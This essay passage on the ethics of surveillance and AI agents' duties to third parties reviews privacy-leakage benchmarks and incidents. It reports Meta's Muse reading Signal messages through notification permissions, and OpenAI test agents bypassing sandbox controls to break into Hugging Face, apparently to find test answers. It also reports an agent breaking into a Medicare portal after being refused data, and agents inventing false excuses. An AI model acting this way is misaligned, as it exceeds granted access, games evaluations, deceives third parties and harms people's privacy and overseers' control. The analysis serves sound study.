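| 90% | 90 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Perfect information is worth most to Ruth when she thinks there is a one in six chance that her suspicion of Irene is correct. At that probability, keeping Irene and dismissing her have the same expected cost. A camera priced at 15 is worth installing only if Ruth puts the chance between 15 and 25 percent.

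Lee-Stronach, in *Duty and Ignorance*, defends this kind of calculation for people who think morality consists of duties, not just good results. Holly Smith had argued that if our duties depend on our beliefs, we can never have a duty to inform ourselves. In her example, a manager must lay off either Max or Mina. Justice favours laying off the less productive one, but if the manager doesn't know who that is, she should lay off Max, who joined more recently. Finding out would give her a new and weightier duty, and Smith sees no merit in taking on a weightier duty just to fulfil it. For example, if two friends ask you to feed a cat and a goldfish, and each could easily find someone else, you needn't choose the cat just because breaking that promise would be worse.

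Lee-Stronach replies that Smith considers only what the manager believes and ignores how confident she is. If the manager thinks Max and Mina are equally likely to be the less productive one, she has about a 50 percent chance of choosing unjustly. If an investigation would be right 99 percent of the time, that chance falls to 1 percent, so she should investigate.

The probabilities needn't be exact. Ruth may be able to say only that her suspicion is between 5 and 20 percent. Across that range, the statement check is worth at least 2.5, which is more than its moral cost. The camera is worth between 5 and 16.7, so whether it is justified depends on a more precise estimate than she has.

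The weighing view distinguishes a glance at a receipt from a month of filming, and Ruth can use it to decide what to do. But it goes wrong when many people each gain a little. Suppose Irene's agency has 1,000 clients and could improve its rotas by secretly recording how she spends her evenings at home. If the wrong to Irene counts for 15 and each client would gain 0.02, the total gain of 20 would outweigh the wrong, so the view would permit the recording. Yet nobody suspects Irene of anything or is in danger, and it seems clear that the agency may not record her.

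### Wrongs that small gains can't outweigh

The constraint view is appealing because Irene could say that her claim exists to prevent exactly this kind of trade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* defines a constraint as a moral reason against a type of act that is stronger than one's reason to prevent other acts of that type. For example, one should not lie even to prevent several lies. By the same reasoning, Ruth should not read Irene's diary even to stop two strangers from reading other people's diaries.

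Ruth often can't tell in advance whether she will wrong anyone. Suppose she is looking for her mother's passbook in a kitchen with 20 drawers, and each drawer has a 4 percent chance of containing something private of Irene's. A rule against taking any risk would stop her from opening even one. A rule that allowed risks below 5 percent would let her open each drawer but seemingly forbid her to open all 20, since that carries a 56 percent chance of intruding.

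The encyclopedia illustrates the same puzzle with two skiers, each about to set off a deadly avalanche, perhaps without knowing it. A rule of this sort can permit a marksman to shoot them one after the other but not both with a single bullet. Some philosophers reply that the limit applies separately to each person at risk. This reply doesn't help with the drawers, because everything private in them belongs to Irene.

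A constraint can also be written as a sum. In one version that the encyclopedia discusses, saving any number of lives counts for at most 100, while killing an innocent person counts for 1,000 against. No number of lives saved would justify an act certain to kill an innocent person, but enough of them could justify a risk of up to 10 percent. If improvements to rotas likewise counted for at most 10 in total, the agency could never justify recording Irene, however many clients it had. So the weighing and constraint views may disagree more about which benefits should have a ceiling than about whether to count wrongs.

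Unless it is softened in some such way, the constraint view forbids too much. Suppose a ring has disappeared. Irene has told Ruth that she never uses pawnbrokers, but a pawnbroker's envelope with Irene's name on it is lying open on the kitchen table. Looking at the receipt inside would be a small intrusion, and there is no emergency, but most people would think Ruth may look.

### Should more suspicion mean more permission?

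The law usually demands better grounds for a more intrusive search, and the threshold view extends this to people like Ruth. Its great advantage is that it gives Irene some control, because she can usually avoid giving grounds for suspicion by behaving honestly. She has no influence over how useful filming her would be.

The view is less plausible when suspicion falls on a group. Suppose residents of a care home keep waking up with bruises, and one of the 20 night staff must be responsible, so each is 5 percent likely to be the culprit. If the threshold were 30 percent, the manager could not put a camera in the ward at night, and without one she might never get the evidence to raise her suspicion of anyone.

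The threshold view also conflicts with the calculations as suspicion grows. When Ruth is 90 percent sure, she ought to dismiss Irene anyway, so the camera is worth only 2, yet on the threshold view this is when she has the most right to use it.

The conflict is smaller for the police, because a court needs much more proof than Ruth does. Evidence is most useful at the level of suspicion where the two possible decisions are equally bad in expectation. That level is one in six for Ruth, but 10 in 11, or about 91 percent, for a court if convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. Evidence therefore becomes more useful to the police as their suspicion rises, until they are almost certain, so a rule that ties permission to suspicion suits their work well.

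People may also think that a thief has no right to complain about the camera. If so, filming Irene wrongs her only if she is honest, and the expected wrong is 15 times the chance that she is. At 10 percent suspicion this is 13.5, still more than the film is worth. At 40 percent it is 9 against a value of 12, and at 90 percent it is 1.5 against a value of 2. The camera becomes justified at about 13 percent and stays justified however high the suspicion is, as a threshold view implies.

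But wrongdoers keep some claim to privacy, as Allen argues. If filming a thief were half as bad as filming an honest person, the camera would be justified only when the chance that the person is a thief is between about 14 and 40 percent. So how far permission to investigate should grow with suspicion depends a good deal on how much privacy people lose by doing wrong.

Ruth should use both tests. The value of the answer should decide whether she looks at all, because nothing justifies an intrusion that can't change what she does. How strongly she suspects Irene should affect whether she may intrude on her in particular, except where someone in a small group must be responsible and there is no gentler way to find out who. At 2 percent she has too little against Irene to justify intruding. At 90 percent she already knows enough to act, and though she may still want the film to put her mind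 at rest or to win the argument, those are poor reasons to intrude.

Ruth's calculation does leave out Irene's next client. If Irene is a thief, dismissing her does Ruth no harm but exposes that client to theft, so proof has some extra value. This is a reason for Ruth to tell the police or the agency what she has found and let them investigate, since they have more training and supervision than she does.

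### Evidence one is not meant to have

The exclusion view fits well with what we blame people for. Suppose Irene goes on stealing, and Ruth could have found out only by reading Irene's diary. Ruth's mother could hardly complain that Ruth left the diary alone. Ignorance is a poor excuse if one is to blame for it, and most philosophers agree, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*. But Ruth isn't to blame for not knowing about the thefts.

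Lee-Stronach gives a reason to think such evidence may also be worth less. He warns against assuming that an act is better whenever it comes closer to an ideal, since the parts of an ideal can depend on each other. Suppose the manager could compare Max and Mina only by violating their privacy. Learning who works harder might bring her closer to a fair layoff without making her decision better. Arguably, rewarding merit serves justice only if the employer also respects the people she is comparing.

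But some evidence is worth having even if getting it requires an intrusion. For example, Anna should read Ben's messages if he has been depressed and has gone missing without his phone.

A defender of the exclusion view can reply that reading the messages isn't wrong overall in that case, and that the view excludes only evidence that would be wrong overall to obtain. That is true, but the view then doesn't help Ruth decide whether to install the camera, because to apply it she would first have to work out whether installing the camera was wrong overall. The exclusion view is more useful afterwards, when someone asks whether Ruth should have known.

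### Asking before looking

A less intrusive check does a smaller wrong, and it can also make a more intrusive one unjustified. When Ruth's suspicion is 1 in 6, the camera is worth 16.7, slightly more than the wrong it does. If she checks the statements first and finds nothing, her suspicion falls to 1 in 11 and the camera is worth only 9.1, too little to justify using it.

Asking Irene may be more useful than checking the statements, depending on what Ruth would otherwise do. At 40 percent suspicion, she would dismiss Irene. A clean set of statements would lower her suspicion to 25 percent, which is still high enough for dismissal, so checking them could not change her decision. She needs evidence that could clear an honest carer.

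Suppose that 80 percent of honest carers could produce receipts for the shopping if asked, and that no dishonest carer could. Of 100 carers under this much suspicion, 60 are honest, and 48 of them could clear themselves with receipts. Ruth would then dismiss 12 honest carers instead of 60, and her expected cost would fall from 12 to 2.4. Asking is therefore worth 9.6, most of the 12 that a perfect camera would be worth. If Irene has no receipts, Ruth's suspicion rises to 77 percent, and the camera is worth less than 5.

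Asking has its own drawbacks. It shows Irene that Ruth suspects her. If Irene is stealing, it also warns her, and she may stop for a month or forge some receipts. If Ruth fears that Irene will take her anger out on Ruth's mother, Ruth should arrange for someone else to be in the house before she raises the subject.

Ruth may also use what other people volunteer. If a neighbour mentions that Irene has been selling jewellery, Ruth can take it into account and ask Irene about it. But if Ruth then asks him to watch where Irene goes, he is spying for her, and she needs the same justification she would need to spy on Irene herself.

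Ruth may owe it to Irene to check even when checking has no value for Ruth. *Do Your Homework!* suggests that before settling on a belief that damages someone, we should be able to answer the most demanding reasonable objections that person could make. If Irene can fairly object that Ruth never looked at the receipts, Ruth hasn't done enough. This argument doesn't justify filming Irene for her own good, since the paper allows that other interests can override the right to such a check, and that privacy may sometimes oblige us to leave a question alone. An honest carer might prefer the camera to losing her job, but Ruth can find that out by offering it openly.

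### When Irene agrees

If Irene agrees to a camera, most of the wrong to her disappears, and a film worth 10 may be worth having even at 10 percent suspicion. But the value of her agreement depends on what would happen if she refused. At 40 percent suspicion, Ruth would otherwise dismiss her, so the offer gives Irene a way to keep her job. At 2 percent, Ruth has no good reason to dismiss her, and if she threatens to do so unless Irene agrees, she is using Irene's need for work to get something she has no claim to.

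Irene can't agree on behalf of Ruth's mother, who would be filmed in her own kitchen every day. Ruth wants the camera for her mother's sake, but if her mother understands the proposal and refuses, Ruth shouldn't install it.

### When ignorance puts someone in danger

Suppose Ruth finds bruises on her mother's arms instead of missing cash. She can't excuse herself later by saying that she preferred not to know. In the encyclopedia's entry on responsibility, John presses a button that starts a treadmill while Mary is standing on it. He seems blameless if he didn't know she was there, unless his ignorance was his own fault. If Ruth ignored the bruises, her ignorance would be her own fault.

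When there is a safe alternative, a greater danger doesn't always justify a more intrusive search. Suppose the loss from keeping a violent carer is 1,000 instead of 100. At 10 percent suspicion, keeping Irene now has an expected loss of 100, but dismissing her still has an expected loss of 18, so perfect information is worth 18. It would still be worth 18 if the loss from keeping a violent carer were a million, because information can't be worth more than the expected loss from the safe option.

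So if the wrong of using a camera counted for 25, the camera would never be justified, however great the danger, as long as Ruth could replace Irene at a cost of 20. The danger does justify acting at once, perhaps by sending Irene home on full pay while someone competent looks into the bruises.

This changes if playing safe would do great harm. Suppose Irene is the only carer for miles around, so Ruth's mother would have to leave her home if Irene were dismissed. If the harm of dismissing an honest carer is therefore 500, information is worth 100 at 10 percent suspicion, which easily justifies the camera. Someone who holds the constraint view could reach the same verdict by calling this an emergency.

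### Acting without the answer

Ruth will often have to leave the question unanswered, but she can sometimes make the answer matter less. Suppose she replaces her mother's bank card with a prepaid one that holds only the week's shopping money, which prevents any serious theft, and the trouble of doing so counts as 3. Information about Irene's honesty is then worth at most 3, so Ruth has no reason to film her, however much she suspects her.

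The encyclopedia's entry on uncertainty discusses a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson that shows how someone can act well without knowing what would be best. Jill, a doctor, is treating a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but she can't tell which. Jill ought to prescribe drug A, although she is certain that one of the others would be better. We would blame her for prescribing B even if it happened to cure him.

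In the entry, a complete cure is worth 100, relief 90, and death minus 100. Drug A is therefore worth 90, and each of the others is worth 0 on average. Finding out which drug is the cure would add only 10 to the value of prescribing drug A, although guessing would risk the patient's life. If Jill could find out only by looking through the medical records of a neighbour who had taken drug B, and that wrong counted for 15, she should prescribe drug A without looking.

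The manager has a similar option. If she could compare Max and Mina only by spying on them, she can lay off Max because he joined more recently. That rule may not identify the less productive employee, but she can state it openly and apply it without learning anything that either of them would rather keep private.

People who act well in this way may still have something to regret. Swenson describes a business owner who can't afford to pay her staff a living wage and pays them as close to it as she can. She does what she ought to, but the shortfall is still regrettable. If Ruth asks Irene, checks the receipts, remains doubtful and lets her go, she may have done nothing wrong. But Irene may have lost her job despite being honest, so Ruth should give her decent notice and tell her the real reason.

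Ruth should also not treat her decision as settling whether Irene stole. Matthews cites the philosopher Catherine Rioux's argument that exemplary friends who hear something incriminating about a friend leave open the question of what he did. An employer owes less than a friend does, but a 40 percent suspicion means that Irene is more likely honest than not. That suspicion may be enough for Ruth to end the arrangement, but she should not tell the neighbours or the next family that Irene is a thief.

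## What does an AI agent owe to people it looks up for someone else?

Ruth knows Irene and will have to face her if she gets it wrong. Helen, who owns the flat that Ben and Anna want to rent, has never met Ben. She has 100 applications and an AI agent that can use the web and her email, messages and calendar. She tells it to find out whether Ben would be a good tenant. Helen is the agent's principal, the person it acts for. Ben is a third party, because the task affects him but the agent isn't acting for him. Unless somebody tells him about the search, he can't object to it or correct what it finds.

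An AI system probably can't owe Ben anything in the way Helen does. But Helen is responsible for sending it to look, and the company that built it decided how it does such tasks. The agent's duties to Ben are best understood as duties that Helen and the company have to him about what they make the agent do.

### What Helen can permit

The agent gets its permissions from Helen, so it can't have more than she has. She may read the payslips Ben sent with his application and ring the previous landlord he named as a referee, so the agent may do both. She may not get his medical records by posing as his doctor, so she can't authorise the agent to do it for her. She can waive her own claims, for example by letting the agent read her diary, but not Ben's.

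The agent may need stricter limits than Helen because, as with the court records, some of what people tolerate depends on how much work it takes. Suppose a thorough search takes Helen 40 minutes. Searching for all 100 applicants would take her about 67 hours, so she would look up only the three on her shortlist. The agent could search for all 100 overnight. It would then have looked into the lives of 97 other people, even though nothing it found about them could have changed Helen's decision.

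What the agent remembers also matters. If Helen reads that Ben once fell out with a neighbour over a fence, she will probably forget it by spring, but the agent might keep it on file and mention it two years later, when Ben asks her to repair the boiler.

Mistakes are also more serious when many people use the same agent. If Helen confuses Ben with another man of the same name who was evicted, Ben loses one flat. If hundreds of landlords use an agent that makes this mistake, he may lose every flat he applies for and never learn why.

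An agent could also be more discreet than Helen. It could read Ben's payslips, tell her only that his income covers the rent, and then delete them, so she would never know what he earns. This would be better for Ben, provided that the agent reports only what Helen needs and the company behind it keeps no copy.

### Whose information is it?

Suppose the agent emails Ben's previous landlord for a reference. If the email mentions that Helen must let the flat by Monday because she is behind on her mortgage, the agent has leaked her information and she can complain. If the email mentions that Ben has been seeing a debt adviser, he can complain for the same reason. He may also have a complaint if the agent searched for his debts and told nobody, because Helen had no business looking for that information.

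Researchers often use "leakage" to mean any disclosure to the wrong recipient, whoever the information is about. Several studies from 2026 use Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity to test agents for leakage.

*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) mostly tests whether agents protect their own user. Each test in its benchmark, AgentCIBench, has an invented set of personal apps, an ordinary request, a recipient, and a list of what the agent's message must include and leave out. In one, the user asks the agent to send a colleague the list of office supplies, which is on the same screen as the user's personal shopping. The agent fails if the message includes any of the personal items.

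On average, the 15 tested agents leaked something in 67.9 percent of the 117 scenarios. An agent could do the task well and still leak. Gemini 3.1 Pro included everything it should have in 96.6 percent of scenarios but leaked in 98.3 percent, while Claude Opus 4.7 included everything in 81.2 percent and leaked in 13.7 percent. Refusals can make an agent look more careful than it is. One model leaked in only 18.8 percent of scenarios, but it refused 41.9 percent, so it leaked in about a third of those it attempted.

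These rates are a poor guide to how often agents leak in ordinary use, because Goel and Gurevych generated the scenarios with a search that favoured cases where other AI agents had completed the task and leaked. They treat the results as a ranking of agents.

### An applicant's background check

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) study cases closer to Ben's, because the sensitive information can be about someone other than the user. In one of their tasks, a recruiter asks an agent to send a hiring manager an update on a job applicant. An agent running on GPT-6 Astra found the applicant's background check and included sensitive details from it in the message, although the manager didn't need them. This might embarrass the recruiter, but the applicant has the more serious complaint.

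Their benchmark, AgentCIScope, has 936 tasks in 11 kinds of application, including email, documents and calendars. They tested 12 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. The share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 94.4 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Running each task five times raised the share by 4 to 19 percentage points, so an agent that doesn't leak information on one run may do so on the next.

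The agents were much better at protecting information that looks secret. They leaked credit card numbers in 17.1 percent of cases on average, but personal preferences in 84.7 percent and booking details in 76.5 percent. So an agent might protect Ben's bank details and still tell the previous landlord about his regular Thursday appointment.

Here too the researchers made leaks more likely. They had a language model reword the requests, for example to ask for a message the reader could understand on its own, which encourages an agent to add background. They also had a language model decide what was private. It judged each item from the viewpoint of someone strict about privacy, someone pragmatic and someone unconcerned, and the researchers kept only items for which all three viewpoints gave the same answer. That should remove many doubtful cases, but it doesn't show that real applicants would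 agree with the model's judgments.

### Longer jobs and better safeguards

An agent that handles Helen's whole search will do several tasks in a row, and each is another chance to leak private information. These risks add up, as they did when Ruth had 20 drawers to open. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 986 sequences of about six tasks each. New emails and calendar entries arrive between tasks, and each sensitive fact has a list of the people who may know it. The models avoided any improper disclosure in 68.1 to 89.5 percent of single tasks, but in only 13.0 to 52.9 percent of whole sequences.

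The sensitive facts often concern third parties. In a smaller trial, an agent asked to share a volunteer's details with a food bank's coordinator included the volunteer's history of addiction. The agent had 87 privacy failures in 240 steps, and in 67 of them it completed the user's task, so the user would have had little reason to notice anything wrong.

Simply telling the models to respect privacy changed the share of clean tasks by at most 3.2 percentage points, and sometimes lowered it. Staab and colleagues propose a method that makes the agent plan before it acts. The agent works out where each piece of information came from and what the recipient could infer from it, then sends the minimum, blocks the message or asks the user. This raised the share of sequences without a detected violation by 22 to 55 percentage points. But when the agent is unsure whether to pass on something about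 the volunteer, it asks the user, so the volunteer still has no say.

Other researchers have had more success with simple measures. Goel and Gurevych tried three, which cut leakage by 33 to 36 percentage points among the tasks that agents attempted, and the agents also did the tasks better. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested models that were given a user's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, and asked to fill in a request to another service while preparing a product offer. A planted memo claimed, with varying degrees of pressure, that the service required these details. Stricter privacy instructions helped some models much more than others.

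The researchers tested five versions of DeepSeek and Claude models, each on 24 combinations of memo and privacy instruction. The best version disclosed protected details in 5 of its 24 calls and the worst in 18. Disclosure fell from 66.7 percent of calls under the weakest instruction to 26.7 percent under the strictest. Under the strictest, the two DeepSeek versions disclosed nothing, but the three Claude versions disclosed protected details in 8 of 18 calls. The samples are small, the profiles are invented, and the researchers captured the requests before anything was sent. Still, 8 failures in 18 calls are enough to show that a written instruction does not reliably prevent disclosure. Dong and colleagues built a separate check that inspects each request before it goes out.

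All of these researchers score agents on what they pass on. Staab and colleagues deliberately leave out anything that never reaches a recipient, which is reasonable for their purpose, but an agent could open every document about Ben on the web and still get a perfect score if its messages were discreet. To test gathering, researchers could ask an agent whether Ben's income covers the rent, put the answer in the first payslip, and count how many other records the agent opens.

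### A message from her sister

Muse is an AI agent that Meta launched in September 2026. Meta says in *Introducing Muse* (2026) that users choose which apps Muse connects to, that it checks with them before sensitive actions such as sending an email, and that they can see a full record of what it has done. These protections are for the user.

A Meta employee who used Muse, Meta's AI agent, on her own phone reported that it had reminded her to answer a message from her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. She said she hadn't given Muse access to other apps. A colleague replied that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones, according to *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times.

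Reuters then ran tests with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research organisation. When they asked Muse to read Signal messages, it did so through notifications on an Android phone and through screenshots and accessibility tools on an Apple laptop. In both cases it bypassed the feature users are supposed to use to connect apps. The same requests failed on an iPhone. Since the testers asked for the messages, the tests show that Muse could read them but not how often it does so unprompted. The evidence of unprompted reading is the employee's post.

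Meta's spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, called the cases "isolated incidents" and said that Muse can use other apps only through permissions people explicitly grant. Even if he is right about the permission, the employee may also be right that she never agreed to this. Someone who lets an app see her notifications during setup may not realize that it can then read her private messages. Shivam notes in *AI agents pose new challenge to encrypted messaging privacy* that permissions granted for one purpose gave access to another app in ways users might not expect.

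But even if the employee had understood everything and agreed, her sister still hadn't. In the Los Angeles Times article *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard*, Veronica Rivera, who studies privacy at Georgia Tech, says more generally that an agent that reads your messages is "also reading what your friends and family sent you".

A defender of Muse could say that people lose control over a message once they send it. The employee could have shown the message to her husband, and people who write to a chief executive know that a secretary may open the letter. This is a good argument where senders know about the practice, and senders may come to expect agents as they expect secretaries. It is much weaker for Signal, which people choose largely to keep companies from reading what they write. The sister could reasonably expect that only a person would read her message, and she had no chance to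 leave anything out.

Signal responded on November 20 by making it harder for AI assistants built into phones to capture its messages. Its president, Meredith Whittaker, wrote in the announcement that such capture "imperils the privacy of all the participants in a conversation" (quoted in TechRadar's *Signal can now block AI agents out of your private chats*). But each user can switch the protection off on her own phone. Engadget's *Signal now blocks screenshots by default to stymie AI agents* points out that the sister's settings don't protect her messages once they are on someone else's device. Help Net Security's *Signal blocks AI assistants from peeking at your private messages* (2026) reports that the company wants Apple, Google and Microsoft to let any app opt out of AI access. That would protect the sister better, although Signal would be making the choice for her.

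Other employees said Muse had sent them what looked like strangers' information, including two bank balances. Meta said the model had made up many such messages. Reuters couldn't establish whether the information was real, so it is unclear whether Muse exposed any stranger's private information.

### The seller's address

Matt Robb, who reviews technology in Toronto, let Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace in late September. Without his knowledge, it accepted an offer, gave the buyer Robb's home address, and replied "Yep, I'm here!" when the buyer arrived late at night. Robb later found that he had chosen "always allow" when he connected Muse to his Marketplace profile, where he had entered the address for pickups.

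The address was Robb's, and he had given Muse permission to use it. He complains that he didn't understand how much he had permitted, and Meta could fix that by having Muse ask again before it gives out an address. That wouldn't help the employee's sister, because Muse would be asking the wrong person. The buyer has a small complaint too, since he relied on something false that Muse told him.

The Straits Times reports that Meta's terms make users responsible for what Muse does. The security writer Bruce Schneier, quoted in Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*, says the companies that release agents should be responsible for the harm they do, as a dog's owner is. Schneier's view seems fairer to someone like the sister, at least when the user didn't know what the agent was doing, because Meta chose the default permission and she never accepted its terms.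 But if Helen tells her agent to find whatever it can about Ben, she shares the blame.

### Loyal to whom?

Some researchers want agents to be more loyal to the people they act for. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 disclosed a user's budget and lease constraints while negotiating a rental. Suppose Ben has an agent too, and it mentions that he could pay £1,500 a month for the flat, which is advertised at £1,300. Helen now has a reason to ask for more. Ben's agent has served him poorly, and a tenant with little money and no lawyer may need a loyal agent more than his landlord does.

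Huang and colleagues trained small models against a simulated opponent that tried to work out the user's secrets from each reply, which cut leakage by 31 to 44 percentage points in single exchanges. The researchers define loyalty as protecting the principal's information and resisting manipulation, and they say that truthfulness and legal and safety obligations limit it. So they don't defend loyalty as an agent's only duty. If it were, Helen's agent would pose as Ben's bank if that worked.

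Protecting the user can also mean deceiving someone else. *Say Something Else* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied how agents can hide a user's private reasons when they write messages for her. In its example, an employee wants time off for a second job interview without her supervisor knowing. The agent can leave the reason out, describe it vaguely, or replace it with a plausible false one. Across 792 scenarios and seven models, the false reason gave the best balance of privacy and usefulness. It kept 98.5 percent of the usefulness of a message with no privacy protection, compared with 86.6 percent for leaving the reason out.

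But Xiao and colleagues measured how well the false reason worked, and an agent that makes up a dentist's appointment has lied to the supervisor. The employee is entitled to keep her interview private, but saying she needs a day off for personal reasons would do that honestly, even if it invites questions. The researchers also rewrote any scenario about somebody else's information because they wanted to study how people protect their own, so their results don't bear on how an agent should treat what it knows about Ben.

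Anthropic's constitution takes a middle position. It distinguishes Claude's principals from other people Claude deals with, and says Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation without representing its interests. Claude also shouldn't harm or deceive third parties on a principal's behalf, and the values it should weigh include privacy and freedom from undue surveillance. On this approach, Helen's agent needn't argue for Ben, but it shouldn't trick his referee, and it should consider whether Helen needs to know what she has asked for.

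The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec contain something closer to a rule, which is that models should not provide private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available somewhere online. A model may give a public official's office number but not his personal one. This protects Ben even when each fact is easy to find, and it doesn't depend on the model weighing his interests correctly every time. Its drawback is that what counts as private depends on the setting, as the Model Spec acknowledges. Helen has a legitimate interest in whether Ben pays his rent, but a stranger doesn't. A model that read the rule strictly would refuse them both, and one that read it more loosely would have to make the judgements the rule was supposed to avoid.

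Neither document is evidence of how the companies' models behave. Claude models had the lowest leakage in the tests by Goel and Gurevych and by Guo and colleagues, but not in the one by Dong and colleagues. None of these researchers tested whether the published rules caused the lower leakage.

### Telling Ben

Developers' rules mostly don't address the fact that Ben doesn't know about the search, but European data-protection law does. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), anyone who obtains Ben's data from another source must normally tell him within a month what they hold and where they got it. They also need a lawful basis for using the data at all. Purely personal or household activities are exempt, but letting a flat for money probably doesn't qualify. In the United States, a landlord who rejects an applicant because of a report from a tenant-screening agency must tell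 the applicant and name the agency. That rule generally doesn't cover a landlord's own searches, and it is unsettled how far it covers an AI agent that compiles a similar file.

The law can also limit what an agent's maker does with the data afterwards. In late October 2026, X began training AI models on third-party data from its agent, Grok Bot. UA.News' *Irish regulator halts X AI training on Grok Bot data* explains that this includes information two people share about a third, such as holiday photos sent to a friend who uses the agent. The Irish Data Protection Commission asked X to stop, and it did. The commissioner, Dale Sunderland, said that agents were not a problem in themselves, but that regulators had to examine whether companies could lawfully train on the data collected. Gerke writes in *Irische Datenschützer stoppen Grok-Training* that giving an agent something for a task doesn't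 license its lasting use to develop a model. So even if Helen's agent may receive Ben's payslips, its maker may not use them to train the next version.

Ben can use his rights only if someone can reconstruct what the agent did. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report from a March 2026 meeting of 30 experts in Valencia on the risks of AI agents, describes some of the difficulties. Different companies may supply the model, the tools and the memory, so that nobody controls the whole process. A detailed log can also be a form of surveillance, since a complete record of Helen's search would be a file on Ben. The report suggests layered records, limits on who can read them and rules about how long to keep them. Helen's agent could, for instance, record which pages it opened without copying their contents.

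Helen could spare Ben most of this by having the agent write to him first. It could say that it is an AI system working for her, list what she wants to know, and ask him for the evidence. If it then finds something that counts against him, it should show him before she decides. Writing first would warn a dishonest applicant, who might delete some old posts, but he couldn't delete his previous landlord's account of whether he paid the rent. A shortlist of three would take three emails, and Ben would have a chance to explain that the man who was evicted was somebody else.

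## Is it wrong for an AI agent to gain access it was not given?

Ben's previous landlord, Mr Shaw, replies to Helen's agent with a link to Ben's rent record. By mistake, the link also opens a folder of files on Mr Shaw's 30 other tenants. The agent can now enter the folder, although Mr Shaw has given it permission to see only Ben's record. If it enters the folder, it does so without permission, and if it opens the file on Ben's old neighbour Joan, it also reads about her.

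Who can complain depends on what the agent does. If it could enter Mr Shaw's folder but doesn't, nobody can complain about the agent, though the tenants could complain that Mr Shaw is careless. If it enters, Mr Shaw can object, because he decides who uses his folder. If it reads Joan's file, she can object as well. If the agent instead learned of Joan's arrears from Mr Shaw's email, without entering anything, she could blame only him.

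Now suppose the link works properly, but the agent obtains a password to the whole folder and never uses it. This is access acquisition, like Anna adding her fingerprint to Ben's phone. Thomson and Munch think someone who buys an X-ray device violates nobody's right to privacy until she uses it, and on their view the agent hasn't violated Joan's right either. But people could still object to the agent having the password because of the risk it creates, the power it gives someone, or Mr Shaw's right to decide who can get in.

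### Access that nobody uses

An agent usually leaves a record of its work, so a password it obtained may stay in a log that employees or thieves can open. Suppose the password opens a clinic's 50,000 patient records, and there is a 1 in 500 chance each year that someone finds and misuses it. Misuse is unlikely, but on average 100 patients a year would lose their privacy, and none of them agreed to that risk for someone else's task. Their complaint weakens as the risk falls, so they would have little to object to if the agent deleted the password a minute later.

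Someone who can read your file whenever he likes also has power over you, even if he never reads it. You depend on his restraint, and you may feel you have to stay on good terms with him. With an AI agent, it isn't obvious who has this power. If nobody at the company running the agent knows about the password, nobody there can use it to threaten or favour a patient. The company gains the power when an employee finds the password in the log. So this objection applies mainly to companies that keep such passwords after finding them.

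The owner's right to decide who enters doesn't depend on risk or power. If a man lets himself into a closed bakery every Sunday, sits at a table for an hour, and leaves everything as he found it, most people would say that he wrongs the baker, even though he learns nothing private and the baker never notices. This right already counts against the unused password, because the agent has changed who can get into Mr Shaw's folder. But the buyer of the X-ray device has done nothing to anybody's house. By the same reasoning, a company that trains a model able to break into hospitals hasn't yet violated any hospital's right, though it may be putting the patients at risk.

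### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, with their usual safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

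The agents seem to have been trying to do well on the test. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators think the agents guessed that the platform held reference solutions, and went after those instead of solving the challenges. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), the evaluation group METR concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the scoring worked. Either way, the agents went into these systems because an answer about the test might be there, not to learn about Hugging Face or its customers.

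IBTimes UK also reports that, according to Hugging Face, the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that looked connected to the tests. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* warns against treating those datasets as the full extent of the intrusion. The agents also reached an internal database, service credentials and some source code. Most of what they accessed therefore belonged to Hugging Face, which had the clearest grounds for complaint.

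Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the company noticed suspicious activity on July 19, told Hugging Face the next day and went public on July 21. California's lawyers say instead that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

### The Medicare statistics portal

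In November, Australian ministers released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the second case, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* puts them in order. Early on June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from a government institute, then broke into the portal that publishes statistics for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

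OpenAI had documented the break-in by August 12, 54 days after it happened, and took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal. It used an address meant for tips from the public, and staff found the message about 36 hours later. They took the portal offline on September 15, and the prime minister's office heard about the break-in on September 19.

According to the OpenAI statement in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and the company found no evidence that it had read patient records. If that is right, no patient can complain that the agent read their records. The government can still complain that the agent entered a system after being refused access and left a small test file on it. A larger worry for patients is that the agency didn't notice. OpenAI's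 chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the break-in might never have come to light without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also said that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents with its agents.

### Anthropic's disclosure and a code in an inbox

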